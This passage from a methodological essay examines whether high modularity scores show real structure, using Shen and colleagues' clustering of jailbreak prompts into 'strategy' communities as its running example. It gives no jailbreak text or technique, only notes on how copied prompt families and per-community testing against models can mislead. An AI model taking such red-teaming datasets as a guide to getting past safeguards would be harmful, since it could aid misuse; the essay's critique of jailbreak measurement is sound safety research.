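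McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the sum of the first terms the edge contribution and the sum of the second terms the degree tax. The edge contribution is the share of edges that lie inside groups. The degree tax is roughly the share that would lie inside groups if we cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. A random edge end belongs to group i with probability d_i/2m, so both ends of a randomly rejoined edge belong to it with probability (d_i/2m)².

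An example graph has six prompts, A to F, and seven edges. Three edges connect A, B and C to one another, three do the same for D, E and F, and one joins C to D. Each triangle contains three edges and has a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the division into triangles has a modularity of 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or 0.357.

| Partition | Edge contribution | Degree tax | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
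| {A, B}, {C, D}, {E, F} | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Six single prompts | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

The division into triangles scores highest, as it should, but 0.357 looks low for such an obvious split. Deleting the edge between C and D, so that nothing connects the two triangles, raises the score only to 0.5. Modularity subtracts the share of edges expected to fall within groups by chance, given the nodes' degrees, and that share is at least 1/k for k groups. Two groups can therefore never score more than 0.5, however sharply they differ, and a score of 0.851 requires at least seven groups.

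The jailbreak graph has 131 communities, so modularity subtracts at least 1/131 from the share of edges that lie inside communities. Given the graph's score, that share must be at least 86 percent (by weight, if the researchers weighted the edges). Few edges therefore cross between communities, but this doesn't show that the communities are separate kinds of prompt, because many graphs without separate kinds can also be divided into groups with few edges between them.

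### High scores without classes

Suppose 100 people each write a prompt, someone makes one edited copy of each, and no other prompts are similar. The graph then has 100 separate edges, and putting each pair in its own group gives a modularity of 0.99. In general, m separate edges score 1 − 1/m, the highest score possible for a graph with m edges. The prompts in each pair really are similar, but nobody would call the pairs 100 strategies.

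Now suppose that each prompt is a slight edit of the one before, until the last resembles the first again. The graph is then a ring, and with 1,405 prompts its maximum modularity is about 0.95. The best partition cuts it into arcs of about 37 prompts. Very few edges run between arcs, and with this many arcs, few edges would be expected to fall within them by chance. Yet all the prompts differ equally from their neighbours, and shifting every cut by one prompt gives a different partition with the same score.

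McDiarmid and Skerman collected the known modularity values for many kinds of graph. The table gives some of them for large graphs with n nodes. For the random graphs, the values hold with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

| Kind of graph | Maximum modularity |
|---|---|
| Ring | about 1 − 2/√n |
| Tree in which no node has more than D edges | at least 1 − 2√(2D/n) |
| Edges placed at random, average degree at most 1 | tends to 1 |
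| Edges placed at random, average degree c above 1 | between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c |
| Random cubic graph | between 0.667 and 0.790 |
| Random geometric graph | tends to 1 |
| Complete graph (every pair joined) | 0 |

Trees are relevant to jailbreaks because copying produces them. If each prompt is an edited copy of one earlier prompt, and is similar enough to share an edge only with its source and its own copies, the graph is a tree. As long as no prompt is the direct source of a large share of the copies, the tree's modularity approaches 1 as the collection grows, even if every prompt uses the same idea.

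In a random cubic graph, each node has exactly three edges, and the connections are otherwise random. Such a graph almost always contains a ring that passes through every node once. The ring uses two of the three edges at each node, so it contains two thirds of all edges. Cutting it into many long arcs, with each arc as a group, keeps nearly all of those edges inside groups. The share of edges expected inside groups by chance, which modularity subtracts, shrinks towards 0. This simple partition therefore scores about 0.667, already near the top of Newman and Girvan's typical range, and a better partition might score higher.

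Chance also raises modularity in less regular graphs. Guimerà and colleagues (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, traced the high modularity of random graphs to fluctuations in where the edges fall. Some sets of nodes happen to have more edges among themselves than expected, and because a graph can be divided in so many ways, a search for the best partition can find these sets. Comparing the best partition with a random partition of the same graph would therefore be misleading. McDiarmid and Skerman note that a random partition scores below 0 on average, so almost any search would seem to have found structure.

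It is fairer to compare a modularity score with that of the best partition of a random graph. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2019) proposes that a score should at least exceed the typical maximum for a random graph with the same edge density. *When are networks truly modular?* (Reichardt and Bornholdt, 2006) predicted that maximum to be about 0.97/√c for an average degree of c. Shen and colleagues kept 0.457 percent of the possible edges, which for 1,405 prompts gives an average degree of 6.4 and a predicted maximum of 0.38. They give the same percentage for their earlier graph of 666 prompts, where the predicted maximum is 0.56. The prediction comes from physics rather than a proof, and the proven upper bound is too loose to help here, but a score of 0.851 should pass this test easily.

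A high modularity score shows only that the edges are not randomly placed, which was already expected. An edge in the jailbreak graph represents a similarity between two texts. If A is very similar to B, and B to C, then A and C cannot be very different. Edges therefore bunch together in any similarity graph, whether or not the texts fall into distinct classes.

### Points scattered in space

A random geometric graph has this property and little other structure. It consists of points scattered at random in a region, with an edge between every pair that lies within a chosen distance, called the joining radius. Davis and Sethuraman (2016), in *Consistency of Modularity Clustering on Random Geometric Graphs*, proved that the maximum modularity of such a graph tends to 1 as the number of points grows and the radius shrinks, provided the radius does not shrink too fast. Their theorem allows the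 density of points to vary, but the region must be in one piece and the density must stay above zero everywhere inside it. The theorem therefore covers points scattered with uniform density, where there are no gaps that could separate one class from another.

The proof starts from a fixed division of the region into K parts, chosen without regard to where the points happen to fall. As the graph grows, the modularity of this division tends to

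1 − 1/K − sum over parts of (s_k − 1/K)²

where s_k is the share of all edge ends that lie in part k. If the parts have equal shares, the last term is zero and the score tends to 1 − 1/K. The edges between parts have dropped out of the formula, because only points within one radius of a border can have an edge across it, and that strip becomes vanishingly thin. Since K can be as large as we like, the maximum tends to 1.

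Davis and Sethuraman also worked out where the best borders lie when K is limited. They approach the division into equal shares that has the least border. When the points are evenly spread, this division depends only on the shape of the region. A long thin rectangle splits across the middle, and any large sample of points will give nearly the same split, although nothing distinguishes the two halves.

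Chellig, Fountoulakis and Skerman (2021), in *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane*, proved that modularity also tends to 1 for random graphs in curved rather than flat space. Like many real networks, these graphs have a few very well-connected nodes. In their model, modularity tends to 1 at every average degree, whereas a graph with randomly placed edges scores lower the more edges it has.

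These theorems describe the limit of very large graphs. A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows what happens at the density of the jailbreak graph. It assumes points scattered evenly in a square with sides of length 1, with the closest 0.457 percent of pairs joined.

1. Ignoring the edges of the square, two random points lie within a distance r of each other with probability πr². Setting this equal to 0.00457 gives a joining radius of about 0.038.
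2. Cut the square into 16 equal cells with three vertical and three horizontal lines. An edge extends 4r/3π horizontally on average, or 0.016, which is also the chance that it crosses a given vertical line. The same holds for horizontal lines, so the six lines cut about 6 × 0.016, or 10 percent, of the edges.
3. Each cell has a sixteenth of the total degree, so the tax is 16 × (1/16)², or 1/16.

The modularity is therefore about 1 − 0.10 − 0.06, or 0.84, with no clusters present. Coarser and finer grids do slightly worse:

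| Cells | Edge contribution | Degree tax | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The maximum is probably higher than 0.84, because an algorithm that can place its borders in the chance gaps between points should score higher than a grid drawn in advance.

The peak at 16 is as misleading as the score, because it follows from the joining radius and doesn't show that the data contain 16 groups. A stricter threshold that keeps only a quarter of the edges halves the radius. The best of the five grids then has 25 cells, and the score rises to about 0.90. Raising the threshold can therefore increase the modularity without making the groups any more real.

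### What the square leaves out

The square's score of 0.84 is close to Shen and colleagues' 0.851 partly by luck. Prompts can differ in many independent ways, so representing their similarity as distance takes more than a square's two dimensions, and simple cuts score lower as dimensions are added. The same calculation gives about 0.75 for points scattered evenly in a cube.

The jailbreak graph also looks quite unlike an even scatter. Shen and colleagues' collection seems to contain many isolated prompts, but an even scatter of 1,405 points at this density would leave only a handful without an edge. Most of the jailbreak communities are tiny, while the square divides best into a few groups of similar size, with nearly 90 points in each of 16 cells. In the tightest of the large communities, nearly every prompt has an edge to every other, which an even scatter would not produce in a sizable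 group. These differences are signs of real clumps, most likely families of edited text.

The modularity score is poor evidence that the published communities are real, since points without any classes can score about as high. The calculation does not show that the communities are artefacts, either. Details that the score leaves out, such as the isolated prompts and the near-copies, are better evidence.

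### Scores from different graphs

If 0.85 is not high in itself, one might still hope to use modularity for comparisons, for instance to say that jailbreaks sort into clearer groups this year than last. Good and colleagues argue against this, because the maximum depends on how many groups the graph contains. For a graph of k similar groups, they derive

Q = 1 / (1 + e_out/2e_in) − 1/k

where e_in is the average number of edges inside a group and e_out the average number leaving it. The first term measures how well separated the groups are, and the second depends only on how many there are.

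One of their examples is a ring of five-node groups. Each group has all ten possible edges among its nodes (e_in = 10) and one edge to each of the two neighboring groups (e_out = 2). The partition that keeps every group whole has a modularity of 0.867 with 24 groups and 0.742 with six. The groups are equally clear in both graphs, so the difference of 0.125 comes entirely from the number of groups.

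In a very large graph, the second term is close to zero. The first term also approaches 1, because the best-scoring partition merges neighbouring groups, so the edges between them count as edges within a group. Good and colleagues mention a web graph of 118 million nodes with a modularity of at least 0.984. They suggest that such a high score may show only that the graph is very different from a random one, and they advise against interpreting a maximum score without knowing what scores to expect from networks with a similar number of groups.

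Louvain also scored higher on the larger of Shen and colleagues' two graphs than on the smaller. A larger graph with more groups tends to score higher anyway, so the difference doesn't show that jailbreaks had become easier to tell apart.

### Null graphs that keep the geometry

A null graph is a random graph that shares chosen features with the real one and lacks the feature in question. Arthur (2026), in *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble*, sets out a test based on such graphs:

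1. Choose a null model, which fixes the probability of an edge between each pair of nodes, and choose the kind of structure to look for, including the number of groups.
2. Find the best-scoring partition of the real graph.
3. Generate many random graphs from the null model.
4. Search each of these for its own best partition.
5. Count how many score at least as high as the real graph. If fewer than, say, 1 percent do, the real graph has structure that the null model does not explain.

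The fourth step makes the test fair, because the search can benefit from chance patterns in the null graphs as much as in the real one. Arthur replaces modularity with a score that divides each group's surplus of edges by its standard deviation, but other researchers have run tests of this kind with modularity itself. The method is slow on large networks, but Arthur considers it practical for about 100 to 1,000 nodes, and the jailbreak graph is not much larger.

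The choice of null model determines what a positive result means. A null that keeps only the number of edges tests for structure beyond density, and one that also keeps the degrees tests for structure beyond some nodes having more edges than others. For networks in space, Arthur describes a "gravity" null that keeps the degrees and the number of edges at each distance. This null fails as a control for similarity on a graph built with a threshold, where every pair closer than the threshold has an edge and no other pair does. With narrow distance bands, the null would have to reproduce the real graph almost exactly, so the test could never give a positive result.

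Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Representation-Aware Modularity with a Distance-Calibrated Null Model*. They observe that when the strength of an edge comes from embeddings, the usual null model accounts for node degrees but ignores the geometry that helped to produce that strength, so the score may reward closeness that was to be expected anyway. They multiply the expected number of edges between two nodes by the average similarity of pairs at that distance. This suits networks whose edges have some independent origin, such as friendships or citations. It would not help with the square, where closeness decides which edges exist. The correction would lower the expected number of edges between distant pairs within a cell and, if anything, raise the score.

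For a thresholded graph, the null model has to move the points and then apply the joining rule again. *GEMINI* (2026), a paper on networks in physical space, uses two null models that would be useful together here. Both scatter the nodes evenly at random and have the same expected number of edges, but the first places edges without regard to distance, while the second takes distance into account. The difference between their modularity scores measures the effect of geometry alone. If prompts lay in a flat square, the two scores would be roughly 0.38 and 0.84 at the density of the jailbreak graph.

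To test whether a high modularity score reflects real classes, somebody would have to decide what a collection of jailbreaks without classes looks like. One candidate for this null model is a simulation that starts from a single text and produces the rest by copying and random editing, at rates that match the lengths and similarities of the real prompts. If Louvain scored 0.85 on the simulated prompts, copying and random editing would be enough to explain the published figure. However, a null model that reproduces every clump in the real data also reproduces any classes. Arthur warns that failing to beat a strict null model does not mean that there are no communities, only that the null model already accounts for them.

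An easier control would use the 13,735 ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues also collected. A researcher could draw 1,405 of these at random, set the threshold to keep the same share of pairs, and run Louvain. This would not be a test for classes in general, because ordinary prompts also have topics and families of copies. But they are not attempts to get past a safeguard, so if they also scored about 0.85, the score could hardly count as evidence that the groups of jailbreaks are attack strategies.

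## Why many different groupings score almost the same

Researchers also use modularity to choose between partitions. Shen and colleagues ran four algorithms on the jailbreak graph and kept Louvain's partition because it scored highest. That is a good reason only if the best partition scores clearly higher than the rest. In most networks, a great many partitions, some quite different from one another, have almost the same modularity, a situation network scientists call degeneracy.

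*Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) gives an example small enough to check every partition. The graph has two triangles and a seventh node connected by one edge to each triangle. There are 877 ways to partition the seven nodes, and two of them tie for the highest modularity.

| Where the seventh node goes | Edges inside groups | Q |
|---|---|---|
| With the left triangle | 7 of 8 | 0.3672 |
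| With the right triangle | 7 of 8 | 0.3672 |
| In a group of its own | 6 of 8 | 0.3516 |

The tie is harmless here because the reader can see that the seventh node sits between the triangles. In a graph with a thousand nodes, which is too large to check by eye, an algorithm returns one of the tied partitions without indicating that the other exists.

### Counting the alternatives

Good and colleagues showed that near-ties are normal in graphs with clear groups. Their argument starts from what happens to the score when two groups, i and j, merge. The edges between them now count as edges inside a group, which raises the score. The degree tax, the share of edges expected inside groups by chance, also rises, which lowers it. The change is

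ΔQ = e_ij/m − 2 (d_i/2m)(d_j/2m)

where e_ij is the number of edges between the two groups, and d and m stand for total degree and number of edges as before.

Suppose the graph consists of k groups of equal total degree, with few edges between them. Each group then has 1/k of all edge ends, and the second term is 2/k². The first term is never negative, so merging two groups lowers the score by at most 2/k². With 20 groups, the score falls by at most 0.005, from a value that could be as high as 0.95.

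The number of such alternatives grows quickly with the number of groups, k. It is smallest when the groups form a chain, with a single edge linking each group to the next. Each of the k − 1 links can be either cut or kept, which gives 2^(k−1) partitions. The number is largest when every group has an edge to every other. The groups can then be merged in any combination, and the number of ways to do this is the k-th Bell number.

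| Groups (k) | Highest cost of one merger | Fewest alternatives | Most alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 16 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 512 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 524,288 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 0.0008 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10⁴⁷ |

Not all of these alternatives score well. If all the groups merge into one, the modularity is 0. But in a chain of 20 groups, 10,946 of the 524,288 partitions merge no more than two of the original groups together. Each involves at most ten mergers, so it lowers the modularity by at most 0.05. If any group may merge with any other, there are about 655 million ways to pair off all 20, each of which also lowers the modularity by at most 0.05.

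Merging two groups barely lowers the score, even when no edges connect them, because modularity compares the number of edges between them with the small number expected by chance. When each group has a twentieth of the edge ends, chance would put only one edge in 200 between a given pair. With more groups, the expected number is even smaller, so merging a pair lowers the score less. Each additional group also at least doubles the number of alternative groupings. Good and colleagues call this highly counter-intuitive, since the best partition becomes harder to find as the network becomes more modular.

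Groups within groups make the near-ties closer. Suppose the best partition has two groups, one made of subgroups a and b, the other of c and d. Pairing a with c and b with d instead changes the score by roughly

ΔQ = [(e_ac + e_bd) − (e_ab + e_cd)]/m

if the subgroups have similar total degrees. Only the difference between the two sets of links matters, and it may be tiny. A collection of copied prompts probably has this layered form, because people edit versions that others have already edited.

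However, an algorithm may not return these alternatives even when they exist. Grassetti and Mastrandrea (2026), in *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy*, ran Louvain 150 times on each of 900 artificial networks with known groups. When few edges crossed between groups, the choice of run hardly mattered. As more edges crossed, it began to matter, and the run with the highest modularity matched the known groups less well than the run that was most similar, on average, to all the others. So the number of groups determines how many near-ties there are, but Louvain may not return them when the groups are cleanly separated. Morea's plots also show Louvain's runs all reaching one partition on a ring of tight groups, but different partitions on a random graph.

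### Disagreement about the largest groups

Near-ties would matter less if the partitions differed only in their small groups. Good and colleagues tested this on metabolic networks, which represent a cell's chemistry, from three species of bacteria. The network for their main example, *Treponema pallidum*, has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They sampled partitions with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse partition and so can move from one high-scoring region to another, and then measured how much the locally best partitions differed from one another.

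For the test, they kept the nine largest groups in each partition and merged everything else into one group. This reduced the distance between partitions by only 0.05 percent, compared with 13 percent in a random graph with the same degrees, so most of the disagreement was about the large groups. Even when they kept only the two largest groups, almost half of the original distance remained. A biologist who studied the largest groups in one high-scoring partition could have been studying groups that an equally good partition doesn't contain.

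The average density of the groups was fairly similar across partitions, but the distribution of their sizes varied a great deal. Louvain's partitions resembled one another more than those from simulated annealing did, with less than half the spread in average density. Good and colleagues conclude that annealing sampled the range of high-scoring partitions more accurately. A researcher who runs Louvain many times may see only part of that range.

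Graphs built from text can show a milder form of this. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) ran Leiden, a refinement of Louvain, ten times with different random seeds on graphs of the people, things and relations that a language model had extracted from documents. The runs agreed well, with an average ARI of 0.94. But on a collection of podcast transcripts, the largest group ranged from 780 to 1,069 nodes, and the number of groups from 2,550 to 2,584. When a question-answering system used the groups to look up material, the sets of nodes retrieved in two runs typically overlapped by only 73 percent.

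Hossain and Sarıyüce also present a theorem that sparse graphs have exponentially many near-optimal partitions. Their experiment is better evidence, because the printed proof shows only that the modularity of these partitions is within a constant of the maximum. For an average degree of 2, one of their own examples, that constant is above 1.4. Modularity is at most 1, so any partition with a reasonable score would fall within that bound.

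### How often algorithms find the best partition

Good and colleagues compared high-scoring partitions with one another without knowing which partition scored highest. Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023), in *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, found the highest-scoring one. They wrote the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of nodes that records whether the two are in different groups. They used a solver that stops only when it has proved that no partition scores higher. This takes too long on large graphs, so they used 60 real networks with at most 2,812 edges and 20 random networks. They then compared eight heuristics, which are algorithms that search for a high score but aren't guaranteed to reach the maximum.

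| Algorithm | Networks on which it found an optimal partition |
|---|---|
| Combo | 55% |
| Leiden | 36.2% |
| Louvain | 18.7% |
| Greedy modularity | 5% |
| Average of all eight | 19.4% |

Louvain missed the maximum modularity on about four networks in five. Its scores were usually close to the maximum, closer than those of any other heuristic except Combo, but a close score did not guarantee a similar partition. Many partitions from the heuristics other than Combo had an AMI below 0.6 with the nearest optimal partition, and some that reached over 95 percent of the maximum modularity still differed substantially from the nearest optimal one. In general, the loss in similarity was larger than the loss in score.

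Partitions with almost the same modularity can have very different numbers of groups. In one of the networks, which records friendships among a Facebook user's friends, the optimal partition has 28 groups and a modularity of 0.7157714, while Combo found one with 13 groups and a modularity of 0.7157709. The two partitions are still similar, with an AMI of 0.949, so the extra groups are probably very small. Another heuristic scored lower than Combo, but its partition had 28 groups and was more similar to the optimal one, with an AMI of 0.971.

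The same team later extended the comparison to 104 networks, about half of them artificial with built-in groups, in *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (Aref and Mostajabdaveh, 2023). The average heuristic found an optimal partition in 43.9 percent of cases, and Combo did so in 90.4 percent. The built-in groups probably made the task easier. Partitions with nearly the highest score could again be quite unlike the best one, according to three measures of similarity.

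Aref and colleagues partly disagree with Good and colleagues. In 89 percent of the 80 networks, only one partition had the maximum modularity. Where several tied, they were usually almost identical. For example, the four best partitions of a protein network differ only in where they place two proteins. The one clear exception was a map of bordering US states, where one optimal partition merges five groups of the other and the AMI between them is 0.34. Aref and colleagues therefore blame the confusion on algorithms that fail to maximise modularity, and recommend exact or approximate optimisation instead.

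This would make results reproducible, which is useful, but it wouldn't make the highest-scoring partition meaningful. The best partition of the Facebook network is unique, but its modularity is only 0.0000005 higher than that of a partition with fewer than half as many groups. That difference is too small to reflect any fact about the friendships. Aref and colleagues do not claim that the partition with the highest modularity is the best description of a network.

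Which grouping scores best can depend on how the edge weights are rounded. In *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, Morea (2026) partitioned a weighted network of research collaborations. Many partitions tied when the weights were rounded to two decimals, and some of those ties broke with three. In a graph of prompts weighted by edit distance, the third decimal means very little, since changing one character in a thousand-character prompt moves the similarity by 0.001.

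### Near-ties in the jailbreak graph

None of these tests used jailbreaks, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Shen and colleagues' graph has about 4,500 edges. The estimate counts them all equally, although the graph weights them by similarity.

Suppose two small communities have no edges between them and a total degree of 20 each, like two sets of five prompts in which each prompt resembles all the others in its set. Merging them lowers the score by 2 × (20/9,000)², or about 0.00001. Louvain's lead over the runner-up, label propagation, is 0.006, about 600 times as much. If all 119 small communities were this size, merging them into 12 groups of about ten would lower the score by only 0.005. The map would shrink from 131 communities to 24 and still score about as high as the runner-up.

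The example shows that modularity gives almost no weight to the number of communities, the figure readers are most likely to remember. But nobody would publish the map in the example, because each community would contain prompts with nothing in common. Louvain would not produce it either, since it moves a prompt or a group only to join a neighbour.

The borders between large communities are a more realistic problem. Suppose two communities each have a total degree of 500, with 20 edges between them (invented figures, but plausible for this graph). Merging them adds 20/4,500, or 0.0044, to the score for the edges now inside the merged community and subtracts 2 × (500/9,000)², or 0.0062, so the score falls by less than 0.002. Maps with 11 and ten named strategies could therefore be closer in score than Louvain and label propagation were. This matters most for the four large communities that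 have the same invented persona as their top keyword, because they seem most likely to have edges between them.

Single prompts can be even harder to place. If a prompt has one edge to a community of total degree 20 and one to a community of total degree 60, modularity is higher when it joins the smaller community, but only by 0.000002. That difference comes from the communities' total degrees, not the prompt's content. One more edge to the larger community would shift the comparison by about 0.0002 in that community's favor, roughly a hundred times as much. Whether that edge exists may depend on whether two texts have a similarity of 0.49 or 0.51.

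Louvain's lead over label propagation in modularity is equivalent to about 27 of 4,500 edges. Girvan–Newman scored 0.048 lower, equivalent to more than 200 edges, and it is reasonable to reject its partition as a poor solution to the problem of maximizing modularity. We cannot tell from a gap of 27 edges how many strategies there are, or which of two strategies a borderline prompt uses.

It might be possible to find the true maximum for this graph, even though it has more edges than any network in the exact tests. A group's contribution to modularity depends only on that group and the total number of edges, so a solver can handle each unconnected piece of the graph separately. *Troika algorithm* (2025), from Aref's group, offers approximate optimisation for weighted networks like this one. Finding the true maximum would show whether Louvain had missed a better partition, but not that the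 runner-up was wrong.

### What the good partitions have in common

Degeneracy is less of a problem for a researcher who looks at many good partitions instead of one. Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, advise brain scientists not to treat any single partition as privileged. One of their suggestions is to record the fraction of partitions that put each pair of nodes together. Across the two tied partitions of the seven-node graph, this fraction is 1 for nodes in the same triangle, 0 for nodes in different triangles, and 0.5 for the seventh node paired with any other node. These fractions describe the graph better than either partition alone.

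Morea uses the same fractions to separate a stable core from the nodes that move between groups. The method runs Louvain repeatedly until new partitions become rare, fixes the nodes that are nearly always grouped together, and then tries every possible placement of the few that remain. On the collaboration network, this found partitions that scored higher than any from the repeated Louvain runs. It also showed which parts of the map a reader could rely on, which is probably more useful than the slightly higher score.

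Another option is to publish the most typical partition. Grassetti and Mastrandrea choose the one with the highest average ARI with all the others, and this gives results close to those of consensus methods, which combine many partitions into a new one. For 93 companies on the London stock market, the most typical partition had four groups and a modularity of 0.3654, while the highest-scoring one had five groups and a modularity of 0.3741. They judged that the typical one followed the division into industries more closely. Because they made this judgement after seeing both partitions, it is weaker evidence than the results from their artificial networks, where the correct groups were known beforehand.

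A stable core may sometimes be too small to be useful. Maria Riolo and Mark Newman have suggested that good partitions are mostly different arrangements of the same building blocks, which would make the blocks the natural thing to report. Aref and Mostajabdaveh partly disagree, pointing out that in the Facebook network the blocks would have to be very small, some of them single people, and arranging them would be the whole task. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats degeneracy as a reason to interpret partitions cautiously, not to give up modularity. This seems right, as long as someone checks how much the good partitions have in common.

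Much of the grouping in the jailbreak graph should survive a change of algorithm. Louvain would have merged almost any two small communities with an edge between them, because the merger would have raised the score, so nearly all the small communities it returned must be unconnected to one another. Some may have an edge or two to a large community, but most are probably separate pieces of the graph, created more by the similarity threshold than by Louvain, and any sensible algorithm would keep them apart.

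The tightest large communities should also stay intact across high-scoring partitions. In the final version of the study, the closeness scores of the 11 named communities range from 0.463 to 0.975. Splitting a community near the top of that range would cut many edges, so a high-scoring partition is unlikely to do it. Near the bottom, a different partition could cut a chain of intermediate versions at another point or attach one end of it to another community.

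Results that depend on those borders are less reliable. Shen and colleagues measured how well each named community worked against a model by testing five of its prompts: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two chosen at random. If a border moves, the earliest or latest prompt may fall into a different community, which changes the strategy's success rate even though the prompts and the model are the same. Repeating the test on several good partitions would show how large this effect is, though it should be close to zero for a community of nearly identical prompts.

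## How the size of the dataset hides small groups

*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) showed that the partition with the highest modularity often merges small groups that have only one edge between them, however clearly each stands out from its surroundings. The size below which this happens, called the resolution limit, depends on the number of edges in the whole graph. Whether a rare strategy gets its own community therefore depends partly on how many other prompts the researcher collected.

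### When a merger raises the score

Merging groups i and j brings the edges between them inside a group but also raises the degree tax. By the formula for ΔQ given earlier, the score rises whenever

e_ij > d_i d_j / 2m

The left-hand side is the number of edges between the two groups, and the right-hand side is the number expected by chance, given their total degrees. If the groups stay the same while the rest of the graph grows, the total number of edges, m, rises and the expected number falls. Once the expected number is below one, a single edge between the groups is enough to merge them.

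This happens in Good and colleagues' ring of five-node groups, which has 264 edges when there are 24 groups.

| Partition | Edges inside groups | Degree tax | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate groups | 240 of 264 | 0.0417 | 0.8674 |
| 12 pairs of neighbours | 252 of 264 | 0.0833 | 0.8712 |

Each group has a total degree of 22, so the number of edges expected by chance between two neighbouring groups is 22²/528, or 0.92. They have one, which is more than expected, so merging the groups into pairs gives a higher score. In a ring of 20 such groups, the expected number is 1.1, so the same groups stay separate. The best partition merges more groups at a time as the ring gets longer. It joins them in threes once there are more than 66 groups, and in a ring of 1,000 it joins about ten, which puts 50 nodes in one community.

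Good and colleagues trace the problem to the random graph used for comparison, in which an edge from any node can end at any other. This is true of few real networks, and certainly not of a graph whose edges come mostly from copying. A single copied passage can put an edge between two families of prompts, and in a large graph modularity counts that edge as evidence that the families belong together.

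### The limit in the jailbreak graph

Shen and colleagues' graph has about 4,507 edges, so 2m is about 9,015, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose two groups of ten prompts have every possible edge within each group, one edge between the groups, and none to the rest of the graph. Each group has a total degree of 91, so the number of edges expected between them by chance is 91²/9,015, or 0.92. The one actual edge exceeds this, so the groups score higher merged. For two groups of eleven, the expected number is 1.37, so they score higher apart.

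The same calculation works for datasets of other sizes if the share of pairs with an edge stays the same. The first row below is the earlier version of Shen and colleagues' graph, and the last is a hypothetical collection ten times as large as the later version.

| Prompts | Edges | Largest fully linked groups that one edge merges |
|---|---|---|
| 666 | 1,012 | 7 prompts each |
| 1,405 | 4,507 | 10 prompts each |
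| 14,050 | about 451,000 | 31 prompts each |

Two groups of eight with one edge between them would thus have been separate communities in the first version of the study but a single community in the second, even if their prompts stayed the same.

A limit of ten prompts is close to the best case, because fully linked groups have the highest total degree for their size. If each prompt resembles only three others in its group, two groups of 31 can merge when a single edge connects them. Extra edges between the groups also raise the limit. Fully linked groups of 12 merge when two edges connect them, and groups of 20 merge when 20 edges do. Even large communities can merge. The two invented communities with a total degree of 500 each scored slightly higher apart with 20 edges between them, but they would merge with 28.

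### What happens to rare strategies

A small group can also disappear into a large one. One edge is enough to merge a fully linked group of five prompts with a fully linked group of 21, because we would expect just under one edge between them by chance. Suppose the five use a strategy that nobody has described before, and one of them borrows its opening from the larger group. The highest-scoring partition then puts all 26 prompts in one community. Its most common words and most central prompt will almost certainly come from the larger group, and so will the name the researcher gives it.

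The rare strategy may also go untested. Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each large community but picked only two of them at random. In a community of 26, both random picks would miss the group of five about 65 percent of the time. Of the other three, the earliest or latest prompt might come from that group, but the most central one probably would not. The developer could then conclude that the model resists the whole community even though nobody has tried the rare strategy on it.

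Adding prompts unrelated to either group can also cause the two to merge. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2007) started with a network of four ten-node groups, which scored far better apart than together. They then attached a fully linked group of 60 nodes by a single edge. Merging the four groups now scored slightly higher than keeping them apart, although nothing among those 40 nodes had changed.

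The same could happen in the jailbreak graph. Sixty near-identical copies of one popular text would add 1,770 edges and raise m to about 6,280. The two groups of eleven that were just large enough to stay apart would then merge, even if neither had an edge to the new text. Removing near-duplicates before building the graph would prevent this, but it would also shrink the families of copies that make up much of this graph. The researcher would first have to decide whether the map should show those families.

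### What the estimate leaves out

Like the estimate of near-ties, this estimate counts every edge equally, although the edges are weighted by similarities that range from 0.5 to 1. Equal weights would cancel out of the condition, but edges inside a group are probably heavier than edges between groups. With invented weights of 0.9 for edges inside the groups, 0.5 for the single edge between them and an average of 0.85 over the graph, the limit for fully linked groups falls from ten prompts to eight. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) also reports that suitable weights can improve the resolution considerably. But weights do not remove the limit, as Kumpula and colleagues point out, because in a large network the weight of even one edge easily exceeds the weight expected between two small groups.

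Merging groups with no edge between them never increases modularity, so the resolution limit applies only within the connected pieces that the similarity threshold creates.

Maximizing modularity leaves every separate piece of up to 14 prompts as one community, whether it is a set of near-copies or two different texts joined by one edge. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculated that a community with fewer than about √(2m) internal edges may be a merger of smaller groups. For the jailbreak graph, that is 95 edges. A connected piece with fewer edges than that always scores highest when left whole, and 14 prompts can have at most 91 edges among them.

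Most of the 119 small communities are probably pieces of this kind, so we can't tell from their number whether they contain distinct strategies.

### Looking inside each community

Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend checking whether each community contains smaller ones, for instance by rerunning the algorithm on each community separately. They tried this on five real networks.

| Network | Groups at the highest modularity | Groups after dividing each one again |
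|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 9 | 57 |
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 27 | 76 |
| Electronic circuit | 11 | 70 |
| Social network | 10 | 21 |
| Nerve cells of a worm | 4 | 15 |

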